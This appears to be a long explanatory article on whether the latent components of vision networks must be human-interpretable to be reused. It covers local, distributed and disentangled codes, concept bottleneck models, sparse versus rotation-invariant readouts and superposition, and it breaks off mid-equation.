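# Must a vision model's latent components be interpretable to be reusable? Symbol-like codes and distributed embeddings

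## Local, distributed and symbol-like codes in vision networks

A vision network is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. Other programs then use this list for tasks such as sorting photographs or grading x-rays. Since the 1980s, there have been two main views about how the numbers should represent an image. On one view, each number or small group of numbers should stand for the same thing in every image, such as redness or the presence of a wheel. People can then inspect the list, and a program for a new task can use just the entries it needs. On the other view, meaning is better spread across the whole list, so that no single number stands for anything in particular. Most strong vision networks work this second way. It is disputed whether parts of a representation must be readable by a person to be reused for a new task.

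### From an image to a vector and a readout

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, which makes 150,528 numbers at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels. A vision network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights set by training, and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Many current networks cut the image into patches, carry one vector per patch through the layers, and combine the patch vectors into one at the end. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, averages 256 patch vectors in its experiments. The final vector, called an embedding, usually has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, called units. A latent component is any piece of the representation that can be singled out: a unit, a direction (a fixed weighted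 sum of units), or, in some designs, a slot or an entry in a learned codebook.

A representation is frozen when the network's weights no longer change. To reuse it for a new task, an engineer trains only a small predictor on top, called the readout. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models of retinal images, gives the standard method. The frozen network $f_\theta$ turns image $x_i$ into an embedding $z_i = f_\theta(x_i)$. The readout multiplies each entry of $z_i$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant to get $\ell_i = w^\top z_i + b$, and converts $\ell_i$ into a score between 0 and 1. Because the network is fixed, an engineer can compute the embeddings once, save them to disk, and then fit the readout to the saved vectors, as in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). The training data can be modest; one readout in *Unbundling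 Multimodal Vision Encoding* learns the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, from 50 images per category.

The accuracy lost by using a linear readout instead of retraining the whole network depends on the network. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) found that linear readouts did significantly worse than retraining, even on tasks with only 1,000 examples. *DINOv2* (2023) introduced a vision network that was trained without labels and whose units were not designed to stand for anything. It reported that retraining this network on ImageNet improved accuracy by only a little over two percentage points compared with a linear readout.

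### Four images in three codes

Suppose the world contains only four images: a circle or a square, in red or in blue. The table writes them in three codes.

| Image | Combination code | Property code (colour, shape) | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Red square | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, +1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

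The combination code uses one unit for each kind of image. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a code with one computing element per entity a local representation. The number of units grows quickly with the number of properties, so ten two-valued properties would need 1,024 units, compared with ten in the property code.

The combination code is useful for some tasks, though. Suppose a task must accept red circles and blue squares and reject red squares and blue circles. A linear readout of the combination code can do this with weights of 1, 0, 0, 1, but no linear readout of the property code can. Whatever the weights, the scores of red circle and blue square add up to the same total as the scores of red square and blue circle, so the first pair cannot both lie above a threshold with the second pair below it. Hinton and colleagues made the same point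 with a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" is not. Units for single letters could not support the decision, but a few units for pairs of letters could. Having a unit for every property therefore does not guarantee that a simple readout will manage every task.

The property code has one unit $c$ for colour and one unit $s$ for shape. It is already distributed by the 1986 definition, because a pattern over several units represents each entity and each unit helps represent several entities. For example, the colour unit helps represent both red images. But each unit still tracks a single property. For the current debate, "distributed embedding" must mean the stronger condition that each property is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many properties.

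The rotated code is the smallest example. It turns the two axes of the property code by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotation loses no information, since $c = (u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $s = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ recover the properties exactly. It also preserves distances, so in both codes a red circle lies 2 units from a red square and 2.83 from a blue square. The combination code also identifies every image, but it places all four at equal distances, so its geometry does not reflect that two of them are red. For any readout with weights $a$ and $b$ on colour and shape, a readout of the rotated code with weights $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$ gives every image the same score. But the properties can no longer be read one unit at a time. When $u$ is 0, for example, the image may be a red square or a blue circle. This can affect a readout that may use only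 a few units or that has few examples to learn from.

The property code also resembles language the most, because "red" and "circle" recur and recombine. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, characterise symbols as readable by people and able to combine into larger expressions in which the basic symbols remain recognisable. Cheng and Chin (2024), in *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Representations with Transitional Dictionary Learning*, explain that a fully symbolic description of an image would be a list of logical statements such as Cat(x) or left of(x, y). They say this is hard to get because someone has to tie each predicate to a part of the picture, and no list of predicates captures every detail. A symbol-like code in a vision network needs only separate, recurring components that can be recombined,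 whether or not any logic operates on them.

Unlike the rotated code, real embeddings can also represent more properties than they have units, which is called superposition.

### Four properties that come apart

Ferrone and Zanzotto classify representations by how people can recover their content. A representation is human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and decodable if it can be turned back into something readable, even if it looks obscure. The property code is both, while the rotated code is only decodable.

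Their example shows that a code can have the first quality without the second. They describe words and brackets by counting vowels, consonants and non-letters, so "mouse" becomes 3, 2, 0. Every number is readable, but an opening and a closing bracket both become 0, 0, 1, so nobody can tell from the code which bracket it describes. They also apply the label "human-interpretable" broadly. They include principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, because each dimension is a known mixture of the original symbols. But a person can write down such a mixture without being able to say what it stands for.

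The question of reuse requires a further distinction within "human-interpretable", between having a fixed meaning and being interpretable. A component has a fixed meaning if it responds to the same property on every input and in every task, whether or not anyone has noticed. It is interpretable if a person can also say what that property is and predict when the component will be active.

Experimenters can easily miss a network's consistent code if they test only for the most obvious description of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts for black against white stones in its internal vectors reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network encoded the board consistently,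 but by whose stones they were rather than by colour.

Whether a property can be decoded depends on the whole vector and on the decoder used. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared two networks trained with a tenth of the labels to a fully supervised one. They came within 1 to 2% of it after retraining but fell 4 to 5% behind when only a linear readout was allowed, and the study concluded that their representations were useful but not linearly separable. Successful decoding also does not show that the network uses the decoded property. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

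Reusability is the most demanding of the four in practice. A component is reusable if it can be used unchanged for a new task, with little data and without retraining the network beneath it. Decodability is necessary for this but not sufficient, because information adds very little to a new task if finding the right decoder takes a million labelled examples.

### Named in advance or found without labels

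The most direct way to get interpretable components is to choose them before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per chosen concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the human annotation of its concept. The network made its final prediction from those units alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For photographs of 200 bird species, they were 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) likens the design to a local code, in which each neuron represents one concept.

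The effect on accuracy varied. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck predicted severity slightly better than a standard network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds it did somewhat worse, misclassifying 19.9% of images against 17.5%. The named units got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear readouts on the standard network's embedding got 9.3% wrong. Koh and colleagues also found that the x-ray bottleneck matched the standard network's accuracy with far fewer training images. But radiologists already use those ten variables to assign the grade the network had to predict, so this result is little evidence about a task that nobody had in mind when choosing the concepts.

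Annotation is an obstacle because concept labels are harder to obtain than labels for the final classes, as *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. Training a unit on a named concept also does not guarantee that the unit represents that concept. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied after-the-fact explanation methods to bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The bird data suggest one way this could happen. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. A unit could then match the labels for crows by recognising the species instead of the wing colour.

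An unlabelled component is one that a network learns without anyone naming the concept it should stand for. The components of "label-free" bottleneck models are different. In the version described by *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), the language model GPT-3, rather than a human annotator, writes the concept descriptions before a second system trains units to match them. The method in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) extracts unlabelled concepts from a trained network, and a person then names each one after looking at the images that activate it most. These components become interpretable only through that inspection, which, according to the paper, does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

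### The claim and its origins

The hope that good components might appear without labels goes back to a small experiment in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). Hinton trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, containing 24 people in total. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relatives who fit. Each person was entered as a single active unit, so the input contained no information about which people were similar, and the next layer had to represent all 24 people with six units. After training, these units encoded categories that nobody had supplied. One separated English from Italian, another gave the person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and another gave the branch of the family.

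None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton explained that each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, so the training task didn't require a separate code for it. A later task that required a person's sex would therefore have had no unit for it to reuse. After learning 100 of the 104 facts, the network was tested on the remaining four and got all four right in one run and three in another. This is encouraging but limited evidence, and Hinton did not compare the network with one whose units mixed the same categories.

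Hinton and colleagues warned that a local code makes it easier to think one understands a network, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent argued in *Representation Learning* (2012) that images arise from factors of variation, such as lighting, shape and material, that tend to change independently of one another. Different tasks depend on different but overlapping subsets of these factors, and the people training a representation seldom know which subsets will matter. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the most robust approach is to "disentangle as many factors as possible" while discarding as little information as practical. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own component, as the property code does. They wanted this in addition to a distributed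 code, and their argument doesn't require that a person be able to name the factors. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) added supporting evidence from an artificial task. Deep networks and every other black-box method tried had failed on it, but it became feasible when the input was fully disentangled.

Later discussions of interpretable, reusable components often conflate these ideas. The strong form of the claim under test is that a latent component learned without labels must be interpretable before new tasks can reuse it. The weak form is that interpretable components are easier to reuse.

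One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, and the readouts on DINOv2 may be one. A defender can answer that each successful readout has found a direction that tracks its category, and that this direction is the interpretable component. The direction $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ in the rotated code also tracks colour perfectly. But if any direction picked out by a task's own labels can count, every working linear readout confirms the claim and nothing could refute it. The component therefore has to be identified before the new task's labels are available.

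Testing the weak form requires comparing codes that hold the same information and differ only in how they arrange it, as the property code and the rotated code do. Even if the property code performed clearly better, that would show a benefit of fixed meaning but not yet of interpretability, because its colour unit would serve a new task equally well if no person ever looked at it.

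## What a new task gains from components with a fixed meaning

If one unit of a representation tracks redness in every image, then a rule such as "accept the image if the redness unit is above 0.5" means the same thing for every image. An engineer who wrote it to sort tomatoes can reuse it to find stop signs. Most tasks depend on only a few properties of an image, so most rules need only a few units, and a rule with few weights can be fitted with few labelled examples. A person can also read such a rule and check that it makes sense.

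Reusing the rule requires only that the unit has a fixed meaning, while keeping the rule short requires that tasks depend on few properties. Only checking the rule requires the unit to be interpretable as well. The argument also needs a comparison with a code that mixes the same properties together.

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) compared what a readout can do with a disentangled code and with a linear mixture of that code, first in theory and then in experiments.

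### Codes that differ by a linear mixture

Let $f(x)$ be the true code of an image $x$, a list of the values of its $m$ factors of variation, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the code that a network has learned. Lachapelle and colleagues call the learned code disentangled if, for every image,

$$\hat f(x) = D P f(x),$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. A code that listed shape first and doubled the colour value, so that a red circle became +1, +2, would still be disentangled. The definition is strict. A unit that gave the cube of a factor's value would fail it, although some other definitions allow such distortions.

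The learned code is linearly equivalent to the true one if $\hat f(x) = L f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $L$. For the rotated code, $L$ is a 45-degree rotation. Other choices of $L$ may stretch some directions more than others, which changes distances but loses no information.

There is some theoretical reason to expect trained networks to differ by mixtures of this kind. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that choose an answer $y$ from a set $S$ with probability

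$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

In an ordinary classifier, $f(x)$ is the embedding and $g(y)$ holds the last layer's weights for class $y$. Many contrastive models also fit this form. They learn without human labels, for example by picking the patch that belongs to an image out of a set of distractors. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one embedding into the other. The log ratio of two answers' probabilities equals $(g(y_A) - g(y_B))^\top f(x)$, and this must be the same in both models. Each pair of answers gives one linear equation, and $M$ independent equations fix an embedding with $M$ entries.

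The theorem requires enough different answers to supply those equations, which for a classifier means at least $M + 1$ classes. It therefore does not cover a network with 2,048 units before its last layer and only the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It also describes the limiting case of unlimited data and complete training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive models with 64-entry embeddings. The two models' embeddings came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more training, more data and wider networks.

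Lachapelle and colleagues need a somewhat stronger assumption, because Roeder and colleagues relate two trained models to each other and not to the true factors. The true factors belong to the same family of linear mixtures only if a linear readout of them would give the right probabilities. In the four-image world, training a network solely to accept red circles and blue squares would not favour a linear mixture of colour and shape, because no such mixture solves the task.

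### Mixing does not affect an ordinary readout

The first result of Lachapelle and colleagues concerns a readout fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the training labels most probable, with no penalty on the weights. Suppose $W$ is a set of weights for the true code. The weights $W L^{-1}$ then do the same job on the mixed code, since

$$W L^{-1} \hat f(x) = W L^{-1} L f(x) = W f(x).$$

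The same is true of any invertible mixture, not just a rotation. Fitting a readout searches the same set of predictors with either code, so the best predictor is the same. The two codes therefore give the same prediction on every image, including images outside the training set.

If a code mixes 100 factors thoroughly, it may have no unit that anyone could name, yet a new task can use the code unchanged and reach exactly the accuracy it would have reached if each factor had its own unit. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim that components must be interpretable to be reusable. The direction that the readout finds does not count as a component, because finding it requires the new task's labels.

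The proof assumes a single best readout, an assumption that often fails when labels are scarce. With 2,048 units and 25 labelled images, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly but give different predictions for new images, so the result depends on which set the fitting method selects. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty). A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so ridge regression makes the same predictions from the property code and the rotated code, however few examples there are. If a mixture stretches some directions, the predictions may differ.

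### What mixing costs a sparse readout

A disentangled code can help when the readout may use only a few components. Suppose the true rule for a task depends on $\ell$ of the $m$ factors. Lachapelle and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the best readout of the learned code has weights $W L^{-1}$. If the code is disentangled, $L$ only reorders and rescales the factors, so exactly $\ell$ components have non-zero weights. If the code is mixed, multiplying by $L^{-1}$ can spread the rule over many more components.

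In the toy codes, for example, a colour readout needs the weights 1 and 0 on the property code, but 0.71 and −0.71 on the rotated code, where colour equals $(u - v)/\sqrt2$. If the readout can use only one unit, it is still perfect on the property code. On the rotated code, its best output using $u$ is $0.71u$, which is +1 for the red circle and −1 for the blue square but 0 for both the red square and the blue circle, so it gives no information about colour for half the images.

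With more factors, the loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 uncorrelated factors of equal variance are rotated so that every unit contains a roughly equal amount of each. A task that depends on one factor needs a single weight on the original code but 100 weights on the rotated one, each about 0.1 in size. A readout limited to five of the rotated units would capture only about 5% of the factor's variance. Other rotations may require fewer weights, and one that mixes the factors only in pairs would require two.

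Lachapelle and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of two kinds of error. Limiting the number of weights reduces overfitting on either code, because fewer rules can fit the training examples by accident. On a mixed code, the limit may also rule out the correct rule, and more data can't fix that error.

But a task that must output $u$, which is high for red circles, low for blue squares and zero for the rest, needs one weight on the rotated code and two on the property code. No set of axes makes every task sparse, so the benefit of a disentangled code depends on whether new tasks align with its factors.

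An ordinary embedding can also be less thoroughly mixed than a random rotation would make it. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard vision network, with a sparse readout of the 2,048 units before it. For ImageNet they needed only 20 to 30 units per class, and the sparse readout they chose for further study reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the dense one. This shows that a sparse readout can work on units that nobody trained to be disentangled. But the readout had to recognise the same 1,000 classes that the network was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the units suit new tasks.

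Wong and colleagues also compared how the two readouts spread their evidence across units. When they kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, the sparse readout still reached 69.8%, while the dense one fell to 58.5%. When they used only the remaining units, the dense readout reached 55.2% and the sparse one 10.8%. The dense readout had evidence for the same classes in many units, so its largest weights explained poorly how it worked.

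### The saving in labelled examples

To measure the effect on new tasks, Lachapelle and colleagues ran a simulation without images. They drew 100 factors from a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring factors, and made each label a weighted sum of some of the factors plus a little noise. The disentangled code was the factors themselves, and the mixed code was a random rotation of them. They used a rotation so that both codes would be equally well behaved numerically. They varied the share of factors used in the label from 5% to 80%, and the number of training examples from 25 to 150.

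They fitted two kinds of readout to each code, ridge regression and the lasso. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation on the training examples. The table gives the results when 5 of the 100 factors mattered. Scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation in new labels that the readout predicts.

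| Code and readout | With 25 examples | With more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled, lasso | Above 0.5 | Best attainable score by 50 |
| Mixed, lasso | Close to 0, the worst of the four | Best attainable score by 150 |
| Disentangled, ridge | Close to 0 | Same as ridge on the mixed code |
| Mixed, ridge | Close to 0 | Same as ridge on the disentangled code |

With the disentangled code, the lasso needed about a third as many examples as it did with the other code. The gain shrank as the task depended on more factors, and all four combinations of code and readout scored about the same once there were enough examples. Ridge regression did equally well on either code, so fixed meaning alone did not help here. The reduction required a disentangled code, a task that depended on few factors, and a readout that favored sparse rules.

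An older result explains why the saving can be so large. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) studies logistic regression, a readout that turns a weighted sum into a probability, when only $r$ of the $n$ input features are useful. With an L1 penalty, a number of examples proportional to $\log n$ and at most polynomial in $r$ is enough to do nearly as well as the best rule that uses those $r$ features. Increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 only doubles $\log n$.

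Ng contrasted this with rotation-invariant learning methods. A method is rotation-invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property, as do support vector machines with most kernels and neural networks trained in the usual way from symmetric random starting weights. Ng proved that for any such method, there is a task where the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of features, $n$. Going from 100 features to 10,000 can require 100 times as many examples.

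In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one useful feature, L1-regularised logistic regression kept a very low error even with 1,000 features. The L2 version's error quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, as features were added. L1 was also clearly better with three useful features, and when every feature carried some information but relevance fell exponentially from one feature to the next.

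These results apply to the choice of code as well as the choice of penalty. The guarantee for the L1 penalty depends on $r$, the number of features the rule depends on, and mixing the features can raise $r$ from one to $n$. The guarantee then no longer implies that fewer training examples are needed. An engineer who wants that guarantee needs both the L1 penalty and a code in which the rule depends on few features.

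Ng's lower bound describes the worst case, and ordinary embeddings may be easier to learn from. Ng points out that support vector machines can work well with very many features if the gap between the classes is wide relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features do harm by increasing the spread. A dense readout might therefore learn from few examples if the classes already lie far apart in the embedding.

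It might also seem that the difference should disappear once there are more examples than features. For labels without noise it can. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, note that plain linear regression then recovers the one useful feature exactly, so the older lower bounds have no force. They proved that noise brings the difference back. In their setting there are $d$ features, each appearing in $md$ training examples, and the label is the first feature plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The error of any rotation-invariant method, beyond the error that noise makes unavoidable, is at least

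$$\frac{d-1}{d} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m}.$$

With 100 features and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this error is 0.495 after 100 examples and 0.099 after 900, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Methods that favour sparse rules can do much better, including ordinary gradient descent with each weight written as a product of two trainable numbers. In the same analysis, Adam, a very common training method, instead fits the noise before the signal. A readout trained with Adam might therefore miss the advantage of a disentangled code.

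The difference persists with yes-or-no labels, which most vision tasks have. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses labels drawn at random from the true probabilities, as when an image has a 70% chance of being labelled "yes". With $n$ examples and $d$ features, of which $s$ are useful, rotation-invariant methods have an excess error of at least the order of $(d-1)/n$, while the product-of-weights method achieves the order of $s \log d / n$. For 2,048 features and 20 useful ones, the numerators are 2,047 and about 152. Their ratio of about 13 is only a rough guide, because the bounds omit constant factors and assume normally distributed, uncorrelated inputs. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, which fits the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, where the difference became too small to matter as examples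 accumulated.

### Learning the factors from many tasks

So far we have assumed that the disentangled code is given. Lachapelle and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, training on sparse tasks can produce one. Their method learns a single code for many tasks at once and gives each task its own readout, which can use at most as many components as the task's true rule has factors. They prove that, among the codes that fit every task perfectly under this limit, the best are disentangled. The training requires labels for the tasks, but nobody has to name a factor or say which factors a task depends on, so the resulting components are unlabelled in the sense used here. Methods that learn from images alone can't guarantee disentanglement without extra assumptions.

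The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks that vary in two ways, one of which is the set of factors they use. For every factor, the tasks that ignore it must together use all the others. If tasks always used colour and shape together, none would give a reason to separate them. Lachapelle and colleagues give a formula for the probability that random tasks fail to meet this condition. With 100 factors, each with a 5% chance of mattering to any given task, that probability falls below 1% after about 285 tasks.

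Tasks that use the same factors must also differ in their weights. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three factors and only three tasks, whose weights are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In a mixed code they construct, the same tasks have weights (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each task still uses only two components, so limiting the number of components does not favor the true factors over the mixture. Adding tasks with other weights on the same pairs of factors would distinguish the true factors from the mixture.

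Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a simple room. The images vary in six factors: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 images and used a random subset of the factors, with each factor included half the time. The labels were noisy weighted sums of those factors. To make the computation tractable, they replaced the strict limit on components with a lasso penalty. They then paired each learned component with one factor, choosing the pairing that gave the highest average correlation. That average was the score, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

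| Training of the readouts | Correlation between factors | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | 0 | 0.99 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0.63 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.9 | 0.79 |

All the methods learned codes from which a linear readout could recover the factors well, except under very strong penalties. The sparse penalty mainly changed how the code arranged the information.

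The results also depended on the tasks being sparse in roughly the right way. When every task used all six factors, the lasso version did poorly and ridge did better. The matching score stayed fairly high when factors appeared only in fixed pairs, even though this violates the condition on the sets. The score also barely changed when many weights were small instead of exactly zero, so exact zeros for irrelevant factors did not seem to matter.

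These scores are for the best penalty strength for each method, which Lachapelle and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true factors. They could not have found it from predictive accuracy, since a mixed code can predict the labels equally well. They did not study how to choose the penalty when the factors are unknown, as they are for photographs.

The last experiment used photographs from miniImageNet, a standard benchmark for learning from few examples. Each task has five new classes with five labelled images each, so a readout must learn from 25 images how to use a representation with about 16,000 entries. Sparse readouts reached about the same accuracy as dense ones while using a fraction of the entries. Different tasks used overlapping sets, which suggests that many entries were useful in more than one context. But nobody knows the true factors of these photographs,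 so the experiment can't show that the entries were disentangled. Sparsity also didn't improve accuracy, even though its largest gain in the simulation came when examples were few. The photograph tasks may depend on more factors than the sparse simulated tasks did, or the learned code may still have mixed the factors, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether a person can check the rule

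None of the proofs or experiments above requires anyone to understand a component. Lachapelle and colleagues describe the true factors as interpretable, and say that what counts as the true code depends partly on what a practitioner finds interpretable. But the mathematics would be the same if no one had a name for the factors.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe what else a component needs before a person can understand it. They imagine a person who turns a knob for each factor, one at a time, and watches the network's components. The person can transfer a factor's name to a component only if the component responds to that factor and no other. Marconato and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to a looser form of disentanglement, which allows any distortion of the factor's value. The component's value must also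 either rise steadily or fall steadily as the person turns the knob. A unit that depended only on size but jumped unpredictably as size increased would be disentangled in this looser sense but almost impossible to read.

The stricter definition used by Lachapelle and colleagues excludes such jumps because it allows only rescaling. It still doesn't ensure that people have a concept for the factor. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple that looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. Those processes are the true causes of the image, but people use the concept of "redness". Concepts also vary between people, so the term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

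Disentanglement and readability may still tend to occur together. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with people recruited online and in small studies where participants thought aloud. Participants adjusted the components of an image-generating model to try to turn one image into another. On artificial data with known factors, their performance distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones. On handwritten digits, there was evidence that training methods known to improve disentanglement on artificial data also made components easier to understand. However, the models for the artificial data had only five components, which a person can explore far more easily than the thousands of units in a typical embedding.

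Checking a rule is different from understanding one component. Wong and colleagues showed people five units that a readout used to recognise an unnamed class, with pictures of what activated each unit and the weight it received. The participants then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse readout and 35.6% for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Both readouts used the same underlying network, so making the readout sparse was enough to make its behaviour easier to predict. The network also matters. Wong and colleagues say that pictures of this kind made from standard vision models are often hard to understand, and they based the ones in their main illustrations on networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

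The theory and simulations therefore support a narrower version of the weak claim, in which "fixed meaning" replaces "interpretable". Components with a fixed meaning make reuse easier when labelled examples are scarce, the new task depends on few components and the readout favours sparse rules. If people can also read the components, they can find faults in a rule that already predicts well. In an example from text, Wong and colleagues inspected a sparse readout on a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of a toxic comment. They found that the model now treated such mentions as evidence that a comment was harmless, and adding the word "christianity" to an insulting sentence was enough to change its prediction.

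## What distributed embeddings gain in return

A code with one unit per factor helps a sparse readout when labels are scarce, but spreading meaning over many units also has advantages. The property code shares some of these advantages fully, so only some of them are reasons to mix properties together.

### Capacity and similarity

The combination code needs a separate unit for each kind of image, so $n$ units can represent only $n$ kinds. If two-valued units can be active in any combination, $n$ of them can form $2^n$ patterns.

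Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument about learning. Methods that divide inputs into separate regions, such as clustering and decision trees, need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions. A network with a distributed code and $N$ parameters can distinguish up to the order of $2^N$ regions, because each parameter helps describe many inputs that are not close to one another. For example, a redness unit can learn from both fire engines and tomatoes.

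But the property code already has this capacity, because its colour and shape units combine freely. Sparse codes have it too. Bengio and colleagues note that if only $k$ units are active at a time, the number of regions can still grow like $2^k$. Capacity is therefore a reason to avoid having one unit per kind of image, but not one unit per property.

The same is true of generalisation by similarity. Suppose images vary in ten two-valued properties, each coded as +1 or −1, and training a linear readout on one labelled image changes its weights in proportion to that image's vector. Any other image's score then changes in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The labelled image's dot product with itself is 10, and with an image that shares nine of its ten properties it is 8, so the second image's score moves 80% as far as the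 first's. In a code with a separate unit for each of the 1,024 combinations, the dot product is 0 and the second image's score does not change. Rotating the property code leaves dot products unchanged, so the rotated code would generalise in exactly the same way.

Similarity between vectors helps only if images with similar vectors have similar correct answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that the number of ups and downs in a target function can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors, so assuming the function is smooth is not enough. The embedding also has to arrange images so that the correct answers for useful tasks change smoothly from one image to nearby ones.

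### More features than units

A stronger reason for mixing is that images may have far more properties than a network has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that compress a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then try to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

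Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training penalises errors in $x'$ more heavily for more important features.

When the network had two dimensions for five features, the number it stored depended on how rare the features were. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

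In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The interference between two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors two steps apart. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative constant can remove the two readings of 0.31. The constant also lowers the correct reading, but making all five vectors about 20% longer can bring it back to 1. The trained networks used both a slight negative constant and longer vectors.

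The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 in the direction of feature 2. Feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62 would give the same vector, so no readout could tell the two inputs apart.

Such collisions are common only if features are common. If each of the five features is independently present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. If each is present in a tenth of them, this happens in only 8%.

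Elhage and colleagues also explain why the ReLU matters. Without it, the training loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2,$$

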